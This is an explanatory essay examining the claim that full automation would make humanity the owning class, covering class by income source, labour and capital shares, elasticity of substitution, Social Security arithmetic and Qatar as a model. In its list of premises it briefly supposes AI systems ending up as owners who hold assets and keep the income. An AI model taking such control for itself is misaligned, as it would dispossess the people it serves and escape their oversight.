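# Would full automation make humanity the owning class? AI, capital and the division between owners and workers

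## Owners, workers and full automation

Most people today get most of their income by selling their labour, or live with someone who does. A smaller number live on what they own, such as shares, rented buildings, land or a business. If machines could do nearly all useful work more cheaply than people, wages would stop supporting most households, which would then need income from another source. According to the owner-class argument, that source would be ownership, and most of humanity would live as owners do now, with AI systems as the workforce. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a version of this argument in *Life after work*, an essay for their company, Mechanize. The argument depends on terms such as "owner" and "full automation", whose loose everyday senses are easy to confuse with their stricter economic ones.

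### Class by source of income

In economics, class often refers to where a person's money comes from, rather than to accent, schooling or occupation. Workers must sell their labour to live, while owners can live on the income from their property, whether or not they also have jobs.

In the last chapter of *Capital Vol. III Part VII*, Karl Marx sorted people by their source of income: wage-labourers live on wages, capitalists on profit and landowners on rent. He then objected that physicians and state officials would also be classes by this standard, since each group has its own source of income, and that vineyard owners would be a different class from mine owners. The manuscript breaks off before he answers. One way around the problem is to ask whether each person could stop working and still cover their living costs. By that test, vineyard owners and mine owners belong to one class, and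 physicians and officials belong to another unless they have large savings.

Many people both own capital and work for pay. The inequality economist Branko Milanovic (2025) describes nineteenth-century capitalism as a society of two classes, people who owned capital and people who had to sell them their labour, and calls that sketch rough but not incorrect. It fits today's rich less well. In *Homoploutia*, Berman and Milanovic (2023) found that 10 per cent of Americans in the top tenth for capital income were also in the top tenth for pay in 1950, compared with 30 per cent now.

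A salaried executive who earns 400,000 a year and holds shares worth 5 million receives another 200,000 a year from the shares at a 4 per cent return. She is an owner, although she also has a job. A colleague with the same salary and 200,000 in shares receives 8,000 a year from them, so he is a worker, however senior. Nobody could see this difference on an organisation chart, but if their jobs disappeared, she would have to cut back and he would be in financial trouble within a year or two.

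Whether a pensioner counts as an owner depends on the pension. Someone who draws on a private fund lives on shares and bonds, so she counts as an owner. Milanovic notes that many elderly people in the Nordic countries get almost all their income this way. A state pension that the government pays out of current taxes is a legal right with no asset behind it. Where those taxes fall mainly on wages, the pensioner is living on other people's work.

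A homeowner with a mortgage might have a house worth 300,000 and owe the bank 240,000. The 60,000 difference is real wealth, but it doesn't pay for groceries, and the monthly mortgage payment comes out of a salary. By this test the homeowner is a worker. Official statistics obscure this by counting the rent that homeowners save as income from capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites a 2015 finding by the economist Matthew Rognlie that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income comes from housing and markups (the margin of prices over costs), not productive capital. A rise that comes from housing can make homeowners richer on paper while leaving them just as dependent on their jobs.

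A citizen who lives on state benefits sells no labour and owns nothing, so she is neither a worker nor an owner. She has a lasting right to part of what the economy produces, but a legislature can raise or cut her share. Full automation could put a great many people in her position. Barnett and colleagues list government transfers beside investments and rent as income that people have apart from wages. It is fairly easy to conclude that everybody becomes an owner if benefits count as a kind of ownership, but much harder if ownership requires property that its holder can sell or leave to a child.

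### Capital and labour shares

Capital is everything productive other than human labour, such as factories, robots, chips, software and land, together with the financial claims on those things. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call AI systems "artificial labour": they are like labour in production because they do tasks that would otherwise need a worker, but like capital because people can own, copy and invest in more of them. When an AI system does a bookkeeper's work, the money goes to whoever owns the system.

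The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners. Suppose an economy of ten people produces 1,000 a year. If all ten work and each earns 60, wages total 600 and the labour share is 60 per cent. The remaining 400 goes to the owners of the machines, a capital share of 40 per cent. These same shares can produce different individual incomes, depending on who owns the machines. If one of the ten owns them all, she gets 460 and each of the others gets 60. If each owns a tenth, everybody gets 100.

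Real labour shares are similar. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, that the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If output in the ten-person economy tripled to 3,000 while each wage rose from 60 to 70, workers would be better off, but the labour share would drop to 23 per cent. The paper estimates that further automation would lower the labour share and raise average wages.

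The Gini coefficient measures how unequal incomes or wealth are, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. For incomes, it equals the average gap between two people drawn at random, possibly the same person twice, divided by twice the average income. The ten-person economy has a Gini of 0.36 with one owner and 0 with ten equal owners.

*Resolving the automation paradox* also holds that a falling labour share necessarily increases inequality, since people own capital so unevenly. An example from Milanovic shows that it doesn't always. Three people have incomes of 150, 60 and 3, and each gets two thirds from labour and one third from capital. The Gini is 0.46. If AI doubles everyone's income from capital, their incomes become 200, 80 and 4. The labour share falls, but the Gini stays the same because everyone started with the same mix of labour and capital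 income. The poorest person still cannot live on her capital income, which has risen only from 1 to 2.

The mix therefore needs its own measure. The economist Marco Ranaldi built an index that is 0 when everyone has the same mix of capital and labour income, and 1 when the people at the top have only capital income and everyone else has only wages. In Milanovic and Ranaldi's comparison of countries, Latin America scored high on both the index and the Gini, as one would expect of a class society. The Nordic countries combined a high index with low income inequality, largely because of those pensioners. No country in their data combined a very low index with high income inequality, though this is mathematically possible.

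### Full and near-total automation

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that surveys AI experts, defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". In a companion question about tasks instead of occupations, it tells respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This difference in wording affects forecasts more than it should, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In a 2016 survey discussed in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, by the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman (2018), the median forecast was 45 years for machines to beat people at every task and 120 years for the automation of every job.

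Full automation is a state in which machines can do every economically useful task at lower cost than a person. Under near-total automation, a few tasks remain for people. Whether this difference matters depends on which tasks they are.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) analyses an economy that needs both cognitive and physical work, with output Y = A · C^(1−β) · P^β, where C is cognitive work, P is physical work, A is the general level of technology and β is a number between 0 and 1. Under competition, this Cobb–Douglas formula gives each input a fixed fraction of income, however plentiful the other becomes. If machines take over all the cognitive work but cannot do one essential physical task, human labour limits P and workers permanently earn the fraction β of income. With β at 0.2, they would get a fifth of all income even if machine thinking were unlimited. This result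 depends a good deal on the formula, since the share need not stay constant under a more flexible one.

The economy may also be able to grow without the tasks that people still do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. In this model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) expands. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their pay settles at the value of the compute needed to replace them. Output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

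*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the true bottleneck is human verification, which means checking what AI agents have done and taking responsibility for it. It also argues that an economy that runs ever more agents without such checks fills up with counterfeit output. Restrepo's result still stands if machines learn to do this verification and people let them do it unsupervised.

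Even an endless supply of tasks for people might not keep wages growing. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can grow indefinitely if enough tasks always stay with people, but not if production also needs an input in fixed supply, because that input slows the build-up of capital and automation overtakes it. In one simulation, wages peak after about ten years, even though infinitely many tasks are still not automated.

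Near-total automation could also split the working class into a small, well-paid group of workers and a large number of people with no wage. Edhan and Hellman find that close to full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs require a human, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

Under full automation, nothing keeps wages up. A person can still undercut a machine by accepting less than it costs to run, but if that is less than the price of food and rent, the job no longer supports anyone. Workers lose the income they were living on, and that loss does not make them owners. Each is then an owner, a recipient of transfers or destitute, depending on what they already had a claim to.

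### Humanity as a whole and each person

Suppose the machines in the ten-person example improve, so that output doubles to 2,000 and wages fall from 60 to 10 each. The capital share is now 95 per cent. If everyone owns a tenth of the machines, everyone gets 200, twice as much as before, and nobody needs to work. If one person owns them all, she gets 1,910, the other nine get 10 each, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to about 0.86.

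In both versions humans own every machine and receive all the income, so "humanity becomes the owning class" is true of both. The phrase conflates whether humans as a whole own the machines with whether each person owns enough to live on, and a yes to one tells us very little about the other. Output per head, which optimists tend to cite, is 200 in both versions.

Suppose the single owner pays a quarter of her machine income, or 475, in a tax that is split among the other nine, and suppose that output does not fall. Each of the nine now has about 63, slightly more than the old wage, and she keeps 1,435, three times what she had before. The nine live a little better than they did as workers and don't work for most of their income, but they own nothing. Whether they have joined the owning class is partly a matter of definition, but each would lose about 53 of that 63 if the tax ended.

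### From Aristotle's shuttles to Freeman's robots

The idea that machines could replace a class of workers is far older than the machines. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Politics* described a slave as a living possession, a tool that can follow orders. If shuttles wove cloth and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he wrote, master craftsmen would have no need of servants, nor masters of slaves. He was explaining why households did need slaves, and he went on to defend slavery for those he thought suited to it by nature. He later adds that masters who can afford it leave the household to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. That is roughly the life everyone would have according to the owner-class argument. But Aristotle considers the self-weaving shuttle only from the master's side and does not discuss what would happen to the weaver it replaces.

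In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*, Marx described industry breaking down a worker's job until a machine could do it. The worker then stands beside the production process as its "watchman and regulator". Marx still considered direct labour indispensable, though subordinate, so he was describing something closer to near-total automation than to full automation. He thought capital worked against itself by reducing the labour that production needs while labour time remained the measure of wealth. In his account, the time this frees goes to a few people, and capital tends to turn everyone else's into more work. For everyone to have free time, he wrote, "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", meaning that they must take over what they produce beyond their own keep.

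Marx's view of machines is more useful for the present question. In the same notebooks, in the pages now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, he wrote that a hand tool makes the worker an independent proprietor, while machinery makes him dependent, but only because he works with it as a wage-worker. Machinery would be just as useful, he argued, if it stopped being capital. One can accept, without the rest of his economics, that the same loom can free a person or make him redundant depending on who owns it.

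Freeman makes a modern version of this argument that doesn't involve revolution. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a 2015 article for IZA World of Labor, he asks the reader to imagine a robot that can do the reader's job and earn the reader's pay. You keep your income and no longer have to work if you own the robot, but if somebody else owns it, they collect what you used to earn and you have to look for worse-paid work. He also observes that top executives, who have more say than most over how they are paid, like to be paid as owners, in shares and options. His later paper states a law of "robo-economics", that the effect of the technology on incomes depends on who owns it.

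Ownership in his sense can mean shares that carry a vote on how a company is run, or just a right to income from an asset with no say over it. Someone with only the income could live like an owner but have no more control over the machines than an employee has now.

The robot in the thought experiment also has the unusual advantage of continuing to earn the old salary. Under another of Freeman's laws, the cost of robot substitutes keeps falling, which lowers pay wherever they compete with people. The robot's earnings would fall for the same reason. A translator who owned one copy of the software that replaced her would own something that anybody else could soon rent for almost nothing. A stake in whatever stays scarce and profitable would protect her, but she is unlikely to know in advance what that will be. Freeman argues that for living standards to keep rising, workers need a larger stake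 in business capital across the whole economy, beyond shares in their own employers.

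## The argument that humanity would become the owning class

Barnett and colleagues accept that wages would collapse under full automation, but they still think most people would end up much richer. They argue that machines that replace workers would keep producing what the workers produced, and that people could then build many more machines. A human workforce takes decades to grow, while an AI workforce could quickly reach trillions of digital workers and robots, or thousands for each living person. One of their headings reads "Humans will be a tiny elite, supported by a vast AI workforce". The income from this output has to go to somebody, and they expect it to reach most people through assets that families already own and through government payments.

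Mechanize's business is automating work, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. That is a reason to check the essay's numbers, but a company can profit from automation and still be right that other people would too.

Barnett and colleagues write in their essay that there is no scenario in which machines take most jobs without also generating massive gains in GDP. But employers would switch to machines even if they were only 5 per cent cheaper than people, and the economy would then gain very little. A large gain requires machines that are far cheaper than people, and enough chips, energy and raw materials to run many of them. That may well happen, but it doesn't follow from the loss of jobs alone. They call a tenfold rise in GDP "very conservative" but give no calculation to support it.

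### Child labour and the welfare state

One of the essay's two historical precedents for people giving up work and living better is the decline of child labour. On traditional farms, children as young as five helped with the work because their families could not afford to keep them idle. Mechanical reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters then increased the food produced per hour of work, and factories made other goods cheaper. Families that no longer depended on a child's earnings stopped sending children to work, while governments set up mass schooling and banned most child labour. Barnett and colleagues give politics part of the credit but think the new wealth made the change possible. They suggest that future laws may likewise treat adult labour as superfluous or even inhumane.

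The history of child labour shows that work can go from a necessity to something the law forbids. But the children who left the fields owned no more than before and depended on their parents' wages. Machines had made an hour of adult work more valuable, and parents spent some of the gain on children they already wanted to look after. Full automation would make the parents' work worthless too, so the household would need some other income before anyone in it could stop working.

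The other precedent is public social spending, which covers pensions, disability support, family benefits, unemployment insurance, housing subsidies and healthcare. In developed countries it has risen from under 10 per cent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. Barnett and colleagues observe that the money goes to people for whom a job would be most burdensome and least useful, such as the elderly, disabled people and parents of young children. AI would put nearly everyone in that position.

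This is better evidence than child labour because it involves strangers paying for one another. But much of the money has come from taxes on people with jobs, and many recipients used to work or will work later. The trend comes from societies in which most households depended on someone's labour, so it is weak evidence about a society in which no household can.

### Six premises

The essay doesn't set its argument out step by step. For most of humanity to become owners in the full sense, with both the income and the control that ownership can bring, six things would have to be true:

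1. **Capital takes nearly all income.** If it didn't, most people could go on living on wages.
2. **Nearly everyone holds a claim large enough to live on.** A claim is any lasting right to part of what machines produce, so this could mean shares, land, a pension or a legal right to state payments.
3. **Claims do not drain away to a few.** Poorer households might sell their shares in a bad year, for instance, while rich ones kept buying.
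4. **Owners control what they own.** People who hold shares in AI companies, or whose government does, can decide what the machines are for.
5. **Claims survive politically.** Governments go on honouring property and benefits when they no longer need most people's work.
6. **No non-human owner displaces people.** AI systems do not end up holding the assets and keeping the income.

Barnett and colleagues argue for the premises about capital income, the size of people's claims and political survival. They say almost nothing about whether people would gradually lose their claims or who would control the machines, and they assume that AI systems would be servants and never owners.

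A comfortable life without work requires only three of these premises: a large enough claim (2), a government that honours it (5) and no AI owner taking the income instead (6). Capital doesn't have to take nearly all income (1), because people could live on wages if those held up. Claims can also shrink somewhat (3). If a family's share of the country's capital income fell by four fifths while total capital income grew tenfold, the family's capital income would still double. The family also doesn't need to control the machines (4), provided that whoever controls them keeps paying. Small shareholders already collect dividends from companies whose decisions they can't influence.

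Power is harder to spread, because it depends on how much a person holds compared with everyone else. For ordinary people to have a real say in what the machines do, everything that comfort requires would have to hold, and ownership would also have to stay widely spread (3) and carry control with it (4). Capital would have to take nearly all income (1) for ownership to be the main source of economic power, because if employers still needed workers, the workers could bargain by threatening to stop work.

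Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about inequality after superhuman AI, describes a future in which the poor have comfort but no power. A tiny amount of redistribution might let them "live like kings" while a few immortal trillionaires controlled most of the resources in space. The essay it replies to, on the blog No Set Gauge, compares even the best case to "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. People without much capital would live well there but could no longer affect anything outside their own social circle. Their comfort would also be insecure, since they could do little if the people in control stopped paying for it.

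### Savings and state payments

Nearly everyone could hold a large enough claim in two different ways, and the essay relies on both. In the private version, people live on their savings. Most families today own something, such as a retirement fund or a house, and Barnett and colleagues argue that in a far richer world even a small holding would probably pay for a comfortable retirement.

A family with 50,000 in shares earns 2,000 a year at a 4 per cent return. If that income rose tenfold along with the economy, the family would have 20,000 a year, which is modest but might be enough to live on. It could get more, because capital's share of income would also be rising, or less, because much of the growth would come from new robots and data centres, and the income from those would go to whoever paid for them. A family that spent all its dividends would get none of that new income.

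A family with no savings earns nothing from capital, however fast the economy grows. Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost no capital before full automation might live dreary lives or even starve, and that the number of such people depends on how widely households hold wealth today. They consider the risk small for citizens of high-income democracies, because those governments already redistribute on a huge scale and because, in their view, the rich have only modest influence over politics. For anyone without savings, the argument therefore depends entirely on government payments.

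Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to expect governments to act. Voters may oppose wealth taxes now because economic growth depends on capitalists, but they might feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax high enough to make fortunes grow more slowly than the economy would eventually make wealth completely equal, an outcome the post considers fairly likely.

Most people in the world are not citizens of high-income democracies. Barnett and colleagues say that virtually every country has spent more on welfare as it has grown richer, so a poor country that grew rich through automation might do the same. But if the machines and the companies that own them are abroad, its government may have little to tax. The essay's argument applies to people in rich countries, and would need another step, such as payments across borders, to cover all of humanity.

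### The $150,000 payment

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much people could receive under the state version. If American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could close the funding gap in Social Security (the federal pension system), lower the retirement age to 18 and pay out an average of more than $150,000 per adult per year.

The essay's arithmetic is right. The US Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026) gives a population of 341.8 million in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18. That leaves 269.8 million adults, and paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost about $40.5 trillion. Federal receipts in the 2026 fiscal year were $5.40 trillion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). Ten times that is $54 trillion, so the payments would use about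 75 per cent and leave $13.5 trillion, nearly twice the federal government's current total spending of $7.40 trillion.

The payments would also be small relative to the economy. Reuters reports a Treasury estimate that the deficit of $1.99 trillion equalled 6.2 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. In an economy ten times that size, $40.5 trillion would be less than 13 per cent of output. Rich countries already spend a larger share than that on social programmes, although their figure includes healthcare. However, output per adult would be about $1.2 million, so someone living on the payment alone would receive roughly an eighth of that.

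The size of the payment depends heavily on the assumption that output grows tenfold. Suppose the government kept its total spending on existing programmes at today's level and divided the rest of its revenue equally among adults. Each would get about $173,000 if output grew tenfold, $73,000 if it grew fivefold, and about $13,000 if it only doubled, which few people could live on. The payment falls faster than output across these cases because current revenue doesn't cover current spending, so the first 37 per cent of growth would only close the deficit.

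The assumption that revenue would rise "proportionally" is more doubtful. Personal income tax and payroll taxes supplied about 87 per cent of US federal receipts in the first ten months of the 2026 fiscal year, and corporate tax about 7 per cent, according to the US Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Payroll taxes and much of the income tax fall on earnings. If wages collapsed, a large part of this revenue would disappear just as the number of people who needed payments rose sharply.

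Congress would have to tax capital instead, though the rate needn't be high. If capital received all the income in the larger economy, an average tax of about 17 per cent would raise the $54 trillion. The rate would be somewhat higher after allowing for the cost of replacing worn-out machines. But the essay's figure is an estimate of what a government could afford if it passed such a tax and stopped companies from moving their profits abroad to avoid it.

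### Qatar

Barnett and colleagues compare this future to Qatar. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of its workforce, and most welfare benefits are available only to citizens. Citizens have minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Barnett and colleagues suggest that all of humanity could live like these citizens if machines replaced the migrants.

The workforce figure is accurate. GLMM's *Qatar*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration, lists 127,477 Qataris among 2.24 million economically active people in 2024, or 5.7 per cent. The essay's pension figure of $5,700 a month includes a housing allowance. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Qatar announces new retirement pension plan and issues Social Insurance Law* (2022) gives a minimum pension of 15,000 riyals a month, about $4,100, plus a housing allowance of up to 6,000 riyals. The firm's *Qatar's Social Insurance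 Law* (2024) says that retirement at 50 requires 25 years of contributions and at least 20 years of actual service. The ordinary retirement age is at least 60.

So a Qatari citizen earns this pension over decades in a job, usually with the state. About 91 per cent of the Qataris in GLMM's table work for government departments or for companies that the state owns wholly or in part. A second GLMM table, also titled *Qatar*, lists 124,251 Qataris as employees and 3,177 as employers. The tables don't record what anyone owns and leave out citizens who don't work, so some Qataris may well live on private wealth. But most Qataris in the labour force are public employees rather than a class of people living on their investments.

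The state can afford all this because of its gas and oil, which brought in 32.7 billion of the government's 37.8 billion riyals of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 87 per cent (Maher and Abouhassira, 2026, *Qatar budget deficit hits $2.83bln as oil, gas revenue drops*). Migrants do most of the country's work, including about 80 per cent of the jobs in fully state-owned companies, but many countries have plenty of cheap labour without having pensions like Qatar's. Qatar's citizens are comfortable because their state has a claim to a very valuable resource and chooses to spend the proceeds on them. This supports the version of the argument that relies on state payments, but not the version that relies on private savings, since Qataris did not become comfortable by holding small portfolios that grew.

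War tested the arrangement in 2026. Iranian attacks knocked out 17 per cent of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas, and the World Bank (2026) reports that disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz reduced exports further. Oil and gas revenue in the third quarter was 75.2 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026). The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the government took in 17.1 billion riyals that quarter and spent 39.9 billion. Salaries alone came to 16.9 billion, almost as much as the government's total revenue.

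Euronews reported in September that Qatar's government had cut its operating spending but spared salaries (*Qatar's budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption*, 2026). This is decent evidence that a rich state will keep its promises to its citizens through a bad year, but weaker evidence that it would do so through a bad decade. The episode also shows the danger of depending on one state's income from one industry. A country that paid its citizens out of taxes on a few AI companies would run a similar risk.

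A larger problem with the comparison is that the migrants are people, so if Qatar is a small model of the world, most of the people in it are not owners. Qatar has 2.1 million foreign workers. The 169,205 who are domestic staff, such as maids, cooks, drivers and gardeners, outnumber all the Qataris in the labour force. A worker picked at random would almost certainly be a migrant living on wages, with no right to most of the benefits the essay describes.

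Barnett and colleagues avoid this by giving the migrants' role to AI systems, which leaves every human in the position of a citizen. But Qatari law excludes most of the country's residents from citizenship, and full automation would not by itself make anyone a citizen of a country with AI profits to share. Those left out could be worse off than Qatar's migrants are now, since Qatar needs its migrants' work and has to pay them something for it.

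## Would capital take nearly all income?

Workers in rich countries have received well over half of national income for most of the time since the Industrial Revolution, even as the number of machines has grown. The first premise of the owner-class argument is that full automation would end this. Whether the premise is true depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

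### The elasticity of substitution

Suppose wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of renting machines. If firms respond by using 5 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20 per cent more, it is about 2. Economists usually build this into a model with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A · [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much capital matters in production, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, with its fixed shares.

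In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. That is the derivative of Y with respect to K, which works out as a·A^ρ·(Y/K)^(1−ρ). Multiplying it by K gives the total income of owners, and dividing by Y gives their share:

capital share = a·K^ρ / [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]

A doesn't appear in the formula, so technology that makes everything more productive in the same proportion doesn't change how income is divided between workers and owners. The share depends on a, σ and the amount of capital per worker.

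Take an economy with an output of 100, in which a is 0.35 and capital starts with 35 per cent of income. The number of workers stays fixed while the amount of capital rises a hundredfold.

| | At the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 153 | 501 | 1,722 |
| Capital share | 35% | 0.5% | 35% | 84% |
| Owners' income | 35 | 0.8 | 175 | 1,453 |
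| Total wages | 65 | 152 | 326 | 270 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines leaves owners with almost no income from them, because there aren't enough people to use them. With an elasticity of 2, owners take most of the income, although wages still quadruple. The owners' share reaches 98 per cent only after another hundredfold increase. With an elasticity of 1.25, the first hundredfold increase brings the owners' share to only 57 per cent.

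### Piketty's thesis and the record so far

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war intervenes. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster than everyone else's. But this makes incomes much more unequal only if capital as a whole keeps earning a large share of income as it accumulates. Piketty thought capital's share tends to rise, which requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1.

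Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They compare capital in the past to water in a desert. If a few people own all the oases, they can charge a lot for water, and any one of them gains by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises, so the owners become poorer while everyone else has plenty of water. Similarly, adding machines used to lower the return on machines and raise wages.

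They cite several kinds of evidence for this. Capital's share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for centuries, which would be an odd coincidence if machines could easily have replaced workers. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour limits production. By contrast, if robots were just as good as workers, an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times as much from a 1 per cent improvement in the robots as from a 1 per cent improvement in the workers. Growth has also been fairly steady, but it should have accelerated if capital could expand without more workers.

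The most direct evidence comes from estimates of the elasticity itself. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. In the worked example, a hundredfold rise in capital would then cut its share of income from 35 per cent to between 0.2 and 21 per cent. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collects 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 after correcting for selective publication and weaknesses in the methods. Both reviews put the elasticity below 1, though their estimates differ.

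Piketty's main evidence to the contrary is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share of income was also lower then. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern reverses once one excludes housing and properly accounts for depreciation and prices.

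I find no good reason in this record to think that simply accumulating more of the old kinds of machine would make workers poor.

 

But these estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, and full automation would remove that need. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots and computers can do everything that labour does, including building more robots. Owners could then keep adding machines without running short of workers, and their share of income would approach 100 per cent. Their share could also rise this far through the weight a in the formula, which increases as machines take over tasks. When a reaches 1, labour no longer matters to production, whatever the elasticity.

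### Wages below subsistence

Wages rise in every column of the table because the formula treats machines as something people work with. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025), who also co-wrote *Life after work*, instead treats AI systems as additional workers. The paper defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Running more AGI is then like adding people to the workforce, and each extra worker adds less to output unless the other inputs to production also increase.

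The size of the effect depends on what else can grow. Suppose output is Y = A · L^0.6 · K^0.3 · W^0.1, where L now includes AI workers, K is physical capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents are illustrative. If AI increases the workforce a thousandfold before anyone can build more factories and railways, wages fall by 94 per cent. If factories and railways also grow a thousandfold, wages still fall by half, because the amount of land has not changed. Technology (A) would then have to double the output from the same inputs to restore wages.

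Labour's share of income is still 60 per cent in this formula, but nearly all of it is paid for the work of AI systems and goes to their owners. With about a thousand AI workers for each person, human wages would be 0.06 per cent of income.

Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years, since AI would also speed up invention, but he doubts it could do so for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, scarce land and energy push wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages had a lower limit then, because workers who couldn't afford food died and the shortage of labour raised wages again. With AI workers, the limit is the cost of running the AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a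 person. Barnett's guess, which is about wages rather than living standards, is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

More capital has raised wages for two centuries because people were still needed to operate the machines or to work in the new industries that cheaper goods made possible. A machine that could run itself and also fill the new jobs would not raise wages in the same way, whether the equation counts it as capital or labor. The argument that AI is a tool, and so should count as capital and raise wages as earlier machines did, is stronger for the years before full automation. In those years, licensing rules and customers who want to deal with a person would protect some jobs, and many other workers could move into supervising AI systems.

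Another reply is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts that people might always find work, but the principle puts no lower limit on their wages.

### Work that only people can do

A single important task that machines could not do might change the result completely. In the model of cognitive and physical work described earlier, people who did the essential physical work kept 20 per cent of all income because the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work was 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, and machines increase the supply of cognitive work a hundredfold, their share rises to 96 per cent. Cognitive work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes on physical work, which is still scarce.

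Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that it could raise labour's share if AI stopped short of full automation, but they doubt that the effect would last. As pay for the remaining task rises, companies can make more by automating it, so any machine that could do the task would eventually be worth building, whatever its price. A lasting bottleneck would have to be a task that machines can't do at all, or one that the law reserves for people.

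It could also be a task that customers want a person to do. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that people will keep paying for company, art and conversation because they come from a human. He notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to about 1 per cent two centuries later, while people found new and better-paid work that nobody had imagined. As an early sign of this preference for humans, he points out that OpenAI's video app Sora had dropped to 59th in the App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around human posts.

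The argument about taste doesn't depend on the app ranking, which is weak evidence about the next century, or on the farm workers, who moved into jobs that machines could not yet do. If people spent a third of their income on human services that needed almost no equipment, labour would get about a third of all income, however good the machines were. Trammell and Patel reply that their argument works even if machines don't replace every performer or artist, as long as people regard the machine-made version as a fairly close substitute and don't rapidly shift their spending towards the human one as machine-made goods become plentiful. There is little evidence on how people would spend their money in such an economy.

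Thompson's own job also suggests that this income might not reach many people. A podcaster can serve a million listeners as easily as a thousand, so a strong preference for human podcasters could make a few of them very rich. Nursing, teaching or live music would employ more people for the same spending, because each worker can serve only a limited number of people at once.

### How much capital can pile up

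Capital's share of income could rise a long way and then stop. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that workers will get almost nothing because machines will replace them more easily. Capital could instead take 60 or 70 per cent of income while labour still matters. For capital's share to approach 100 per cent while people can still do useful work, the stock of capital must keep growing without limit relative to the workforce, so investors must always find it worthwhile to add more.

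An investor who buys a machine needs to recover the value it loses each year and earn something for waiting. Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. Adding 3 per cent for waiting means the next machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, no matter how many already exist. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes AI equipment less attractive to own, because it becomes obsolete sooner.

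In the worked example, capital's eventual share of income depends heavily on the hurdle. Suppose the capital is at first worth one year's output, so that it earns 35 per cent a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital accumulates but never goes below about 12 per cent. If equipment lost only 7 per cent of its value a year, the hurdle would be 10 per cent. The return would always exceed that, so investment would never stop and capital's share would approach 100 per cent. With a hurdle of 33 per cent, investment would stop after the capital stock had grown by about a fifth, and capital's share would be 37 per cent.

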